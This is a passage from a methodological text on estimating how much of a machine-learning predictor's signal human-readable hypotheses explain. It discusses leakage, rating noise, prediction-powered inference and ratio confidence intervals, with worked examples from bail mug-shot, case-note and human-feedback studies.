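| Showing only the relevant passage or part of the image | Cues elsewhere in the input | Cues inside the passage |
| Placebo hypotheses | The total leak from all routes | Which route is responsible |
| Edited inputs | Effects of one particular cue | Cues that nobody thought to edit |
| Comparison with careful human labels | Errors that differ between people and models | Errors that both make |

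A placebo hypothesis names something that the input can't show. For example, raters might judge from a mug shot whether the defendant was born in the first half of the year. Any link between their answers and m(x) must come from something other than the birthday. But a neutral question like this is unlikely to produce much of a halo effect, so a fair placebo for "well-groomed" should be equally flattering, such as "is kind to animals".

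The placebo list should be as long as the real one, and the same scorers should rate both in the same way. If ten placebos explain 47% of the predictor's variance, ten real hypotheses that explain 50% are hardly better than the placebos. Putting the placebos in the baseline instead of comparing the two lists removes only part of the leak. In the example with a leak of 0.3, ten placebos and ten worthless hypotheses together explain 64%, so the worthless hypotheses would still appear to explain 32% of the variance the placebos left.

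Researchers can measure a leak directly by using edited inputs. For example, new raters could score grooming in the pairs of altered mug shots that differ mainly in how heavy the face looks. If m(x) rises by one standard deviation within a pair and the grooming score moves up or down by 0.1 standard deviations, the leak is about 0.1 in that direction. The first table in this section shows how much a leak of that size matters. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the editing, because making a face heavier may also change the hair slightly.

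For labels from language models, the most thorough check is a random sample carefully scored by people. In simulations with 5,000 congressional bills, Ludwig and colleagues used 250 human labels to correct regressions of a bill's topic on facts about its sponsor. This removed nearly all the bias, whichever model and prompt had produced the other labels. In a coverage calculation, the scores are the explanatory variables rather than the outcome, so they need a different correction. A simpler step is to calculate coverage twice on the human-scored cases, once with each set of scores. If coverage is much higher with the language model's scores, they probably contain something that the human scores do not. But people also react to attractive faces and recognise famous names, so similar coverage is weaker evidence that nothing has leaked.

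### Context that belongs in the score

One objection to these checks is that good scoring often requires context. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" may forecast something different for a manufacturer than for a technology company. A reader who sees only those three words can't score "management is pessimistic about growth" correctly. Removing the company's name and industry would lower coverage by making the scores less accurate, and the researcher might mistake the drop for evidence of leakage.

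Context is legitimate if it changes whether the hypothesis is true of the case, and leakage if it changes only the score. For example, a company's industry helps determine what "slow and steady" means, but knowing that its shares later collapsed does not. Wang and Song make a similar distinction between labels that the text supports and labels that are merely true. Sometimes the distinction depends on how the hypothesis is worded. News that a famous investor backs a company may be relevant to "is likely to attract customers" but not to "has low fixed costs".

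To apply this distinction, the researcher can name the permitted context in advance and score the same cases with different amounts of it. Suppose industry is in the baseline throughout, and the results for the earnings calls are:

| What the scorer sees | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The relevant passage | 20% |
| The passage and the company's industry | 30% |
| The whole call, including the company's name | 45% |

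Ten points come from context that the researcher can write into the hypothesis, for example as "management sounds pessimistic for its industry". The other 15 may come from legitimate context elsewhere in the call or from leakage. They shouldn't count towards the hypothesis until someone has identified their source and another scorer can reproduce them from a revised definition.

For some hypotheses, the score should include even a halo effect. Judges also see defendants' faces, and attractive defendants may seem better groomed to them for the same reason they do to raters. Ratings with this bias may therefore be the right measure if the hypothesis is that judges respond to how well-groomed a defendant seems. But if the hypothesis is that judges respond to combed hair and a clean shave, the same ratings overstate how much of the predictor's signal it explains, and a haircut may help a defendant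 less than the score suggests.

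## How far does noisy scoring lower the share?

Random scoring errors make a hypothesis appear to explain less of the predictor's signal than it would with perfect scores, whereas leakage makes it appear to explain more than it does. For example, when raters disagree about how well-groomed a defendant looks, part of the variation in their ratings has nothing to do with grooming, which weakens the ratings' agreement with the predictor.

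### Reliability

Suppose a score s is the sum of the true value v and a random error that is unrelated to v and to the predictor's output m(x). The error doesn't change the covariance between the score and m(x), but it adds to the variance of the score. Therefore

R-squared of s = reliability × R-squared of v

reliability = Var(v) / Var(s)

Statisticians call this reduction attenuation. To estimate the reliability, the researcher can have two people rate the same cases. If their errors are independent, they have only v in common, so the correlation r between their ratings is the reliability of a single rating. Averaging k ratings divides the variance of the error by k, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

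reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the mug-shot study, Ludwig and Mullainathan report that two workers' grooming ratings of the same photograph have a correlation of only 0.14. But they averaged about 10.8 ratings for each validation photograph, so the reliability of the average is

10.8 × 0.14 / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.64

Grooming has an R-squared of 0.0247 on the network's output. Without rating noise, it would be 0.0247 / 0.64, or about 0.039. On judges' decisions, the same correction raises grooming's share of the network's R-squared from 6% to 10%. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't make this correction. The corrected figures and the table below are calculated from their numbers.

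| Ratings per photograph | Reliability | Expected R-squared on m(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| 10.8 | 0.64 | 0.025 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.035 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.039 |

The photographs in the training set averaged only 3.2 ratings each. After matching defendants on these ratings, Ludwig and Mullainathan noticed that some of the new altered pairs still differed slightly in grooming. Noisy ratings may be part of the reason, since two defendants with the same average rating can differ a lot in how well-groomed they really look.

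The 0.64 is probably a little too high, because some photographs will have had fewer ratings than others, and the loss from a missing rating is larger than the gain from an extra one. Some of the noise may be avoidable. If some workers rate everyone high and others rate everyone low, subtracting each worker's average rating removes that difference. The 343 workers gave 192,280 ratings, or about 560 each, which is plenty for estimating their averages.

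Random variation in judges' decisions lowers the R-squared of the hypotheses and of the predictor by the same factor, so it doesn't need a similar correction.

Whether to correct for rating noise depends on the claim. The uncorrected share is how much of the signal the collected ratings explain, while the corrected share estimates how much the hypothesis would explain if the ratings had no noise. Readers can calculate the corrected share if the ratings' reliability is published with the uncorrected one.

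### Errors that repeat

Raters can agree with each other and still share the same error. Suppose a hypothesis is irrelevant, but a halo effect makes every rater's score depend slightly on the prediction, so that the average of unlimited ratings would explain 8% of the variance of m(x). With a reliability of 0.64, the measured R-squared is about 5%. Correcting for the noise raises it back to 8%, but all of that comes from the prediction leaking into the scores.

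Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* that standard corrections for measurement error assume the error is nondifferential. This means that once the true value is known, the score gives no further information about the target. Leakage violates this assumption, and a high correlation between raters can't show that it holds.

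Language models create a different problem. A model may give the same answer every time, so running it twice would suggest a reliability of 1 even if many of its answers are wrong. The relevant quantity is the squared correlation between its scores and the truth, which requires careful human scores for some of the cases. If a model makes mistakes at random, equally often on true and false cases, a yes-or-no hypothesis keeps the following share of its R-squared:

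| Hypothesis is true of | Scorer is 95% accurate | Scorer is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 81% | 36% |
| 20% of cases | 73% | 26% |
| 5% of cases | 45% | 10% |

Rare hypotheses lose the most because false positives soon outnumber true ones. Even a scorer that is 95% accurate removes more than half of the R-squared of a hypothesis that is true of one case in 20.

### How noise moves credit between hypotheses

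When several hypotheses are in one regression, noise in one score also changes the results for the others. Suppose a relevant hypothesis explains 10% of the predictor's variance. An irrelevant hypothesis has a correlation of 0.7 with the relevant one but no connection of its own to the prediction. Raters score the irrelevant hypothesis perfectly and the relevant one with a reliability of 0.64.

| | Perfect scores | Noisy scores for the relevant hypothesis |
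|---|---|---|
| Relevant hypothesis alone | 10% | 6.4% |
| Relevant hypothesis added last | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Irrelevant hypothesis alone | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Irrelevant hypothesis added last | 0% | 0.9% |
| Both together | 10% | 7.3% |

With noisy scores, the irrelevant hypothesis adds 0.9%, because it contains information about the relevant one that the noisy scores lost. In a large sample this contribution will be statistically significant, and held-out tests won't show that the hypothesis is irrelevant. The same happens when the noisy variable is in the baseline. If researchers measure a known trait such as attractiveness with only a few ratings, a new hypothesis that merely overlaps with attractiveness will seem to be a discovery.

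Noise also lowers a hypothesis's share proportionally more when the hypothesis is added last than when it is used alone. In the table, the relevant hypothesis loses 36% of its share when used alone and over half when added last. Overlap with the other hypothesis removes some of the real variation in the scores but none of the noise, so noise makes up more of what remains.

Noisy scoring may matter a lot for grooming, which adds 0.0133 to the R-squared of the known variables and participants' guesses. Ludwig and Mullainathan's coefficients imply that those variables leave about 68% of the variance in grooming ratings unexplained. Noise accounts for 36 of these 68 percentage points, so only 32 reflect real differences in grooming. Noise-free ratings would then add about 0.0133 × 68 / 32, or 0.028, about twice the published amount. The true figure could be well below 0.028, because the other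 variables include rated traits, and this calculation ignores the noise in those ratings, which makes grooming's contribution look larger than it is.

The researcher can correct a joint R-squared by dividing the correlation between each hypothesis and the target by the square root of that hypothesis's reliability, and the correlation between each pair of hypotheses by the product of the square roots of their reliabilities. In the example, applying the usual joint R-squared formula to the corrected correlations recovers the full 10%. The scoring errors must be independent across hypotheses, which is doubtful if the same person scores all of them in one sitting.

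### A machine feature and its description

Even perfect scoring can't recover signal that is lost when a hypothesis is put into words. HypotheSAEs, which names the features of a sparse autoencoder, measures this loss directly. GPT-4o proposes three descriptions of each feature, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether each description is true of each of 200 texts, 100 that activate the feature strongly and 100 that activate it weakly. The system keeps the description whose answers best separate the two groups, as measured by F1 score.

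Movva and colleagues tested whether a better fit leads to better hypotheses. They generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features that predict Yelp ratings, and compared the best-fitting description of each feature with the worst-fitting one:

| | Best-fitting descriptions | Worst-fitting descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Median F1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| R-squared of all 20 on new reviews | 0.76 | 0.61 |

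The features are the same in both columns, so the difference in R-squared comes from the wording. One feature's best description was about disputes over billing or refunds and had an R-squared of 0.10. Its worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem and had an R-squared of 0.003.

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. For an outcome between 0 and 1, take the average outcome when a feature is active minus the average when it is not, ignoring the sign. Replacing the feature with its description changes this gap by at most

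(1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the feature or without the concept)

With an F1 of 0.79, precision and recall can't both be above 0.79, so the limit on the loss is at least 0.21. The significant hypotheses that HypotheSAEs found for news headlines have gaps of 0.09 to 0.26, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that F1. The actual loss is usually much smaller than the limit.

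The F1 score also doesn't measure how often a description fits texts where the feature is inactive, because all 200 texts activate the feature at least weakly. Suppose a feature is strongly active in 1% of texts, and its description is true of 80% of those and 5% of all others. On a balanced sample, F1 would be about 0.86. But in the whole collection, only 14% of the texts that fit the description would strongly activate the feature. Movva and colleagues also tried a measure that compares the most active texts with random ones, and the descriptions selected this way predicted the outcome about as well as those selected by F1.

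On the Yelp reviews, unlike the congressional speeches, replacing the 20 features with scored descriptions lost some signal, lowering R-squared by 0.06, or about 7% of what the features had achieved. Movva and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may be imperfect, that GPT-4o-mini may have misapplied them, or that yes-or-no answers may lose information about how strongly a feature is active. The same mixture of causes could explain the fall from 0.167 to 0.147 in the inflation survey.

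Researchers can separate the three sources of loss by calculating R-squared four times on the same cases: with the original features, with the features reduced to yes or no, with careful human scores for the descriptions, and with the language model's scores. The first drop in R-squared comes from the yes-or-no format, the second from the wording and the third from the scorer. More ratings or a better scoring model can reduce only the drop from the scorer.

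### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Careful human scores for every case are often too expensive. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine a small number of them with machine scores for all cases, and Modarressi and colleagues apply it to the difference in a theme's average score between two groups of texts:

corrected difference = machine difference on all cases − (machine difference − human difference) on the human-scored cases

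The expression in brackets estimates the machine's bias. For example, suppose a language model scores 10,000 mug shots for "unshaven", and people score a random 200 detained and 200 released defendants:

| | Detained | Released | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, all 10,000 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Machine, the 400 | 52% | 36% | 16 points |
| Humans, the 400 | 45% | 38% | 7 points |

On the 400 photographs, the machine scores overstate the difference by 9 points, so the corrected difference is 15 − 9 = 6 points. This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the machine scores are, as long as the human-scored cases are a random sample of each group and the human scores are right on average.

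Good machine scores make the estimate more precise. If the machine and the humans disagree on 15% of photographs in each group, the standard error is about 3.9 points, compared with 4.9 for the 400 human scores alone. Reaching the same precision without the machine would take about 630 human scores.

A later version multiplies both machine differences by a number (about 0.7 in the example) chosen to minimise the error. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this version to compare translation systems. They show that the share of human scores saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and machine values, if machines score far more cases than humans do. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the human scores, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%.

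With few human scores, the method can do worse than using the human scores alone, because the best multiplier is uncertain. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data with n human scores, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help. That is 0.10 for 100 human scores and 0.24 for 20.

### From means to coverage

Kluger and colleagues explain that the original approach, which corrects a regression's loss function, can break down when the machine scores are explanatory variables, as they are in a coverage calculation. They instead correct the final result:

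corrected result = machine result on the other cases + (human result − machine result) on the human-scored cases

The method can estimate correlations, regression coefficients and other quantities. Kluger and colleagues tested it on house prices, using satellite-based predictions of night-time light and road density in place of accurate measurements. They ran 10,000 simulations, each with 40,000 locations, of which 1,500 had accurate measurements. The uncorrected regression consistently overestimated the coefficient for night-time light. The corrected estimate was approximately unbiased and varied less than an estimate from the 1,500 locations alone.

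For a single hypothesis, R-squared is a squared correlation. In one test, *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (Zrnic, 2024) estimated the correlation between age and income from a few real incomes and many predicted ones. Treating the predicted incomes as real gave very narrow confidence intervals that never contained the true correlation. Zrnic's method applies a similar correction to many random resamples of the data, and its intervals contained the true correlation about as often as they should.

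The same calculation works for coverage. Suppose coverage is 24% with machine scores on most of the photographs. On the human-scored photographs, it is 26% with machine scores and 35% with human scores. The corrected coverage is then 24 + (35 − 26), or 33%. The baseline and the predictor need no correction if they don't use the machine scores.

No published study appears to test this for coverage itself, and the theory has gaps. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to a broad class of statistics, including AUC, but for cases where outcomes rather than hypothesis scores are missing. *Semi-supervised Inference for Explained Variance in High-dimensional Linear Regression and Its Applications* (2018) addresses explained variance, also with missing outcomes. Zou and colleagues' result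 also requires the statistic to change roughly in proportion to small changes in the data. R-squared fails this condition when its true value is zero, because it can't go any lower, so the usual confidence intervals are least reliable for the weakest hypotheses.

Noise in the human scores also matters more for coverage than for a mean, because random errors cancel out in a mean but lower an R-squared however many cases there are. If each human-scored photograph has only one grooming rating, with a reliability of 0.14, the method will adjust the machine's coverage towards a figure that is about 86% too low. The small human-scored sample should therefore have many ratings per case, or at least two so that the researcher can estimate their reliability and correct for it.

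## How uncertain is an estimated share?

Even with perfect scores, a researcher can measure coverage on only a limited number of cases, and a different set of cases would give a different share. This sampling error is often large because coverage is the ratio of two small estimated gains.

### One hundred abstracts

Modarressi and colleagues used a small held-out sample of 100 econometrics abstracts, 29 of which matched a team member's research interests. The labels were new, so the language model could not have seen them in training. The five themes were causal effects, new methods, microeconomic questions, financial markets, and networks and auctions. The first four differed clearly between matches and non-matches.

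The baseline is again the 71% accuracy of always guessing "no match", and the ceiling is the language model's direct classification.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage by accuracy | F1 | Coverage by F1, baseline 0 | Coverage by F1, baseline 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classification | 86% | 100% | 0.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Themes, human scores | 85% | 93% | 0.71 | 96% | 90% |
| Themes, machine scores | 81% | 67% | 0.67 | 91% | 76% |
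| Supervised topic model | 73% | 13% | 0.27 | 36% | −62% |

Modarressi and colleagues calculated coverage from accuracy. The two F1 coverage columns are calculated from their F1 scores. The baseline is the F1 score from always guessing "no match" (0) in one column and always guessing "match" (0.45) in the other. If their figure of 0.29 replaced the 0.45 baseline, the topic model's coverage would be −4%.

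F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × matches found / (2 × matches found + all errors)

Accuracy gives the number of errors, so the two figures together reveal how many matches each method found.

| Method | Matches found, of 29 | False alarms, of 71 | Gain over "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classification | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Themes, human scores | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Themes, machine scores | 19 | 9 | 10 |
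| Supervised topic model | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The gain in accuracy is the number of matches found minus the number of false alarms. With machine scores, the themes find almost as many matches as the direct classification but produce four more false alarms. Those four reduce the share by 27 points when it is measured by accuracy but by much less when it is measured by F1, so switching from accuracy to F1 raises the share from 67% to 91%.

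The ceiling is only 15 abstracts above the baseline, so each additional abstract classified correctly adds 6.7 percentage points (1/15) to coverage. If the human-scored themes had classified two more abstracts correctly, their coverage would have been 107%.

### Shares below 0 and above 1

The direct classification's gain of 15 points has a standard error of about 4.8, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 6 to 24 points. Dividing the themes' gain of 14 points by these limits gives shares of 250% and 57%. The two gains would usually be overestimated or underestimated together, which narrows the range, but underestimating the direct classification's gain still inflates the share by more than overestimating it by the same amount reduces it.

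A negative share means that the hypotheses predicted worse than the baseline on these cases, and a share above 100% means that they predicted better than the ceiling. If the hypotheses and the ceiling both predicted worse than the baseline, the share is positive and can look normal, so it is worth publishing both gains over the baseline next to the share. Rounding shares below 0% or above 100% to the nearest limit hides how noisy the estimate is, and rounding negative shares up to zero makes an average over several studies too high.

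Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask how much of a treatment's effect on patients is explained by its effect on a quicker measurement, such as the amount of virus in the blood. *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials* estimates this share for an HIV trial as 0.18 in the second quarter after randomisation and 1.12 in the sixth. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that such a share is undefined when the treatment has no effect. Similarly, the share of a predictor's signal is undefined when the predictor does no better than the baseline.

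True coverage can be zero even when a result is statistically significant. The topic model passes Modarressi and colleagues' permutation test, which shuffles the true labels 10,000 times and counts how often the same predictions do at least as well (p = 0.041). The model guessed "match" eight times. With shuffled labels, on average about 2.3 of these guesses would be right and 5.7 wrong, which would put accuracy 3.4 points below the baseline of always guessing "no match". The test therefore shows only that the model beats eight "match" guesses placed at random. Its gain over the baseline is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so its true coverage could easily be zero.

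### Three ways to calculate an interval

Let g be the gain of the hypotheses over the baseline and G the gain of the predictor, so that coverage C is g / G. Both gains are estimated from the same cases, so their errors are correlated, and any method for estimating the uncertainty in C has to account for this.

A paired bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculates g, G and their ratio. It is called paired because each drawn case keeps its outcome and all its predictions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If the share of positive cases in the population is unknown, the share should vary from sample to sample. Fixing every sample at 29 matches and 71 non-matches would lower the standard error of the direct classification's gain from 4.8 to 3.3 points.

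The delta method, which Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls the Taylor method, replaces the ratio with a linear approximation:

standard error of C ≈ standard error of (g − C × G) / G

The interval is C plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it is always symmetric and finite.

Fieller's method tests every possible share. If the true share is c, then g − c × G is zero on average. The interval, or more precisely the confidence set, contains every c for which

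|g − c × G| ≤ 1.96 × standard error of (g − c × G)

For the human-scored themes, the result depends on how many abstracts count as matches under both the themes and the direct classification. Given the totals, that number could be anywhere from 9 to 22.

| Abstracts that both label as matches | Delta method | Fieller |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 72% to 115% | 69% to 125% |
| 17 | 48% to 139% | 50% to 172% |
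| 9 | 25% to 161% | 38% to 229% |

A paired bootstrap would give limits close to Fieller's here, because direct classification would show no gain in only about one resample in 1,000. Even in the most favourable row, the estimate of 93% is compatible with a true coverage of 70%.

### When the predictor barely beats the baseline

The methods disagree most when G is close to zero. In the table, hypotheses achieve exactly half of the predictor's gain, and the errors of g and G are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.71. Only the ratio of the predictor's gain to its standard error changes.

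| Predictor's gain, in standard errors | Delta method | Paired bootstrap | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 4 | 26% to 74% | 22% to 78% | 22% to 78% |
| 3 | 17% to 83% | 7% to 93% | 7% to 93% |
| 2 | 1% to 99% | −54% to 154% | −196% to 296% |
| 1.5 | −15% to 115% | −162% to 262% | every value |

In the last row, the predictor's gain is not significantly different from zero, so the true ratio could be anything, and only Fieller's method reflects this. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Fieller's intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time in all the simulations. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap did so only when the denominator was at least about three times its standard error. For the direct classification of the abstracts,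 the denominator is 3.1 times its standard error, which only just meets this condition.

Franz also describes a safer bootstrap by Hwang. It resamples the ratio of g − C × G to its standard error, takes its cutoffs from the results instead of using 1.96, and solves for the limits as Fieller's method does. It worked about as well as Fieller's method, and Franz prefers it for data that are far from normal.

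von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, describe a third possible shape for Fieller's set, besides an ordinary interval and the whole line. If the hypotheses' gain is clearly above zero but the predictor's is not, the set can consist of two separate pieces. Suppose the hypotheses gain 0.02 in R-squared with a standard error of 0.008, the predictor gains 0.03 with a standard error of 0.018, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The set then contains everything below −209% and everything above 21%. Since true coverage lies between 0% and 100% when the ceiling is the best possible prediction, the useful conclusion is that it is at least 21%.

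Franz warns that if researchers publish a share only when Fieller's interval is finite, the published intervals can have a confidence level much lower than 95%. This is because samples that happen to overestimate the predictor's gain are more likely to give a finite interval.

### Standard errors that treat the denominator as known

Dividing the standard error of g by G is simpler, but it ignores error in the predictor's gain. Franz found that this often makes intervals too narrow. With paired predictions, it can also make them too wide. For the human-scored themes, it gives a standard error of 30 points, compared with 23 from the delta method if the two methods share 17 labels.

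*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) gives a standard error for completeness that works similarly. It is the standard error of the average per-case difference between the theory's error and the best model's error, divided by the estimated gap between the naive rule and the best model. The formula leaves out the sampling error of that gap. The omitted part is proportional to the share that the theory does not cover, so it matters little for a nearly complete theory. For people's valuations of lotteries that involve losses, the paper reports a completeness of 0.86 for prospect theory (standard error 0.05) and 0.09 for a theory with only one parameter (standard error 0.08). The second standard error is less reliable because it omits 91% of the gap's sampling error.

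Publishing a separate standard error for each model does not solve the problem either. The 2019 version of Fudenberg and colleagues' paper reports that expected utility theory, which lets people value money less or more than proportionally, is 11% complete. Its error is 99.67 (standard error 4.50), and the naive rule's is 103.81 (standard error 4.00). If the two estimates were independent, the gain of 4.14 would have a standard error of 6.0, and completeness could be anywhere from about −20% to 42%. But both rules are tested on the same answers, so much of the sampling error probably cancels, and the standard error of the difference is needed to measure how much.

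### One set of hypotheses or the whole procedure

All of these intervals apply to one fixed set of hypotheses and one trained predictor. They describe how much coverage would vary if the researcher tested the same hypotheses on new cases, but not how much it would vary if the researcher repeated the search with other training data, another prompt or another language model.

Dell and Rambachan judge a procedure by its average coverage over repeated samples. The coverage of one published list, such as "well-groomed and heavy-faced", may be higher or lower than that average.

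A similar distinction exists for ordinary predictive models. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, for linear regression with normal errors, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples better than it estimates the error of the fitted model. With the explanatory variables fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) interprets cross-validation the same way and treats the gap between one model's error and the average error as random noise.

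Cross-validation also makes the usual intervals too narrow, because it uses every case for both training and testing, which correlates the results from different rounds. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 cases and 1,000 variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the width more accurately.

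To measure how much a procedure varies, the researcher has to run it several times. If every run has its own test cases, then

variance of the estimates = variance of true coverage between runs + average sampling variance

Suppose 20 runs give estimated shares with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. The true share then varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(15² − 10²), or about 11 points. If all runs use the same test cases, much of the sampling error is common to them. The spread between runs then understates the total uncertainty, and averaging over more runs does not remove the common error.

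Repeating the search on new samples of data has a clear statistical meaning, but there is no natural population of prompts or models to sample from. Dell and Rambachan list this as an open question. It is therefore better to vary the data, the prompt and the model separately and publish the range of shares for each than to combine them into one confidence interval. These runs are still needed when a language model's randomness is set to its minimum, as Modarressi and colleagues did. They note that this setting usually doesn't make the output fully repeatable. Even if it did, the prompt would be only one of many that a researcher could have written. Publishing only the highest share from these runs would bring back the winner's curse.

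### How many cases are enough?

For R-squared and weak signals, a rough formula shows how many test cases a study needs. With n cases, the predictor's gain G has a standard error of about 2√(G / n). In the best case, the hypotheses' predictions are simply a coarser version of the predictor's, and the delta method gives

standard error of C ≈ 2 × √(C × (1 − C) / (n × G))

The uncertainty is greatest when C is 50%. The table shows how many cases are needed at that value for a 95% interval of a given width.

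| Predictor's gain in R-squared | 50% ± 20 points | 50% ± 10 points | 50% ± 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,600 | 38,400 | 154,000 |
| 0.033 | 2,900 | 11,600 | 47,000 |
| 0.10 | 960 | 3,800 | 15,400 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many cases. For the medical version of the share, *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports that intervals are wide unless the total effect is more than four times its standard error. In this formula, that condition means n × G must be above 64, which is true of every entry in the table.

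Hypotheses that are not a coarser version of the predictor need more cases. If r is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, C × (1 − C) in the formula becomes

C + C² − 2 × r × C × √C

In the mug-shot study, the known features explain 22% of the variance of the network's output, so r is at most √0.22, or 0.47. With 9,604 photographs, the known features' 49% share of the network's R-squared on judges' decisions has a margin of at least ±14 percentage points. The same calculation for grooming and heavy-facedness gives a share of 18% ± 9 points. Narrowing the known features' margin to ±10 points would take about 19,000 photographs, almost exactly the size of the locked set.

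The inflation survey is much smaller, with 589 held-out answers. Its gap between baseline and ceiling is 0.076, so even the best-case formula gives the reported 51% share a range of about 22% to 80%. For the abstracts, a margin of 10 points would require around 2,000 test abstracts instead of 100, if the themes and the direct classification share labels at the rate assumed in the middle row of the abstracts' table.

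Fewer cases may be enough only to compare two sets of hypotheses with the same baseline and ceiling. The set with the larger gain also has the larger coverage, so the researcher can test the difference between the two gains without dividing by the predictor's gain.

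## Why do published shares range from about a quarter to more than four fifths?

In the mug-shot study, all the named features together explain 27% of the network's output. A study of child-protection case notes reports that five themes capture about 84% of the signal. Most of the gap between these numbers comes from how the researchers calculated them, so it does not show that researchers understand child-protection investigators far better than judges.

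### Case notes and mug shots on the same terms

The 84% comes from a 2026 working paper by Jason Baron, Ashesh Rambachan and three co-authors, which Dell and Rambachan summarise in their lecture. The paper studies child-protection investigators in Michigan, who visit the home, interview the family, contact teachers and doctors, and decide whether to open a case. Baron and co-authors found that 36% of investigators outperform a machine-learning model trained on the agency's structured records. The way investigators use those records doesn't explain the gap, so Baron and co-authors searched the case notes for what the best investigators do differently.

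They first trained a predictor on embeddings of the notes, with the decision to open a case as the outcome y. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example of altering text step by step, as the mug-shot study did with faces. Baron and co-authors therefore compared real notes. They grouped cases that had similar risk according to the structured records, took the notes with the highest and lowest m(x) in each group, and had a language model name the differences. It named five themes:

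- corroborated harm or injury
- missing, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse
- corroborated evidence of adequate care
- an absent caregiver, an unstable placement or abandonment
- a caregiver who involves the child in dangerous or exploitative conduct

On held-out notes, these themes achieve about 84% of the predictor's gain in AUC over guessing.

The mug-shot study's 27% is a share of the variance of m(x), so its target and scale both differ from the other study's. When the target is judges' decisions, the same variables have an R-squared of 0.0218, which is 66% of the network's. If the scores are normally distributed, that R-squared corresponds to an AUC of about 0.599, and the share on the AUC scale is (0.599 − 0.5) / (0.625 − 0.5), or 79%. Switching the target therefore adds 39 points to the share and switching the scale adds 13, which leaves only 5 points between the two studies.

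The 27% for named features and the face's 27.3% share of all the predictable signal in judges' decisions are separate figures that are easy to confuse. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated the second without any hypotheses. The named features reach only 66% of the face's R-squared, so they account for about a fifth of all the predictable signal.

The mug-shot and case-note searches differ much more in what they discovered than their shares of 79% and 84% suggest. Much of the 79% comes from gender and other variables that researchers already knew about, whereas all five case-note themes came out of the search. Grooming and heavy-facedness alone reach 18% of the network's R-squared on judges' decisions, or about 42% by AUC. By the square rule, the themes' 84% is roughly 70% in R-squared. Dell and Rambachan don't report the underlying AUCs, but the exact formulas give 65% to 72% if the predictor's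 AUC is between 0.6 and 0.95 and investigators open between 20% and 50% of cases.

### One set of features, two ceilings

Part of that difference may come from the ceiling. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report shares of 67% and 84% for the same features, with only the ceiling changed. They studied seven data sets of the kind that developers use to train language models on people's preferences. Each case is a pair of answers, and y is the one a person preferred. For each data set, they trained a sparse autoencoder to turn the difference between the two answers' embeddings into 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A language model then described each feature after seeing five example pairs.

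Some features show that preferences conflict between data sets. On LMArena, a website where people vote for one of two models' answers, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the HH-RLHF data set, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points.

A logistic regression on the features predicts people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model, a language model trained to predict the choices directly, reaches 0.766. Chance is 0.5, so the regression achieves 0.172 / 0.266, or 65%, of the reward model's gain over chance. Movva and colleagues report 67%, probably because they calculated the share for each of the seven data sets and then averaged the shares. The share is 84% when the comparison is a predictor that uses only the embeddings, which implies that this predictor has an AUC of about 0.705.

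The case-note study also used an embedding-based predictor as its ceiling. If a language model trained on the full notes beat the embeddings by the same proportion as the reward model did, the five themes' share would fall from 84% to about 65%. Measured by R-squared, the share would fall from about 70% to about 42%.

Both human-feedback shares are also measured from a chance baseline, so they include whatever the features gain by capturing people's well-known preference for longer answers. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Including them would probably lower the share, because a reward model might detect correct answers where the features cannot.

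More importantly, these shares are calculated from the features' activations, not from scores for their descriptions. Using description scores instead sometimes lowers the share only slightly, but in the inflation survey it lowered the share by about a third, from 77% to 51%. The 67% for human feedback is about 45% in R-squared, so losing a third would leave about 30%.

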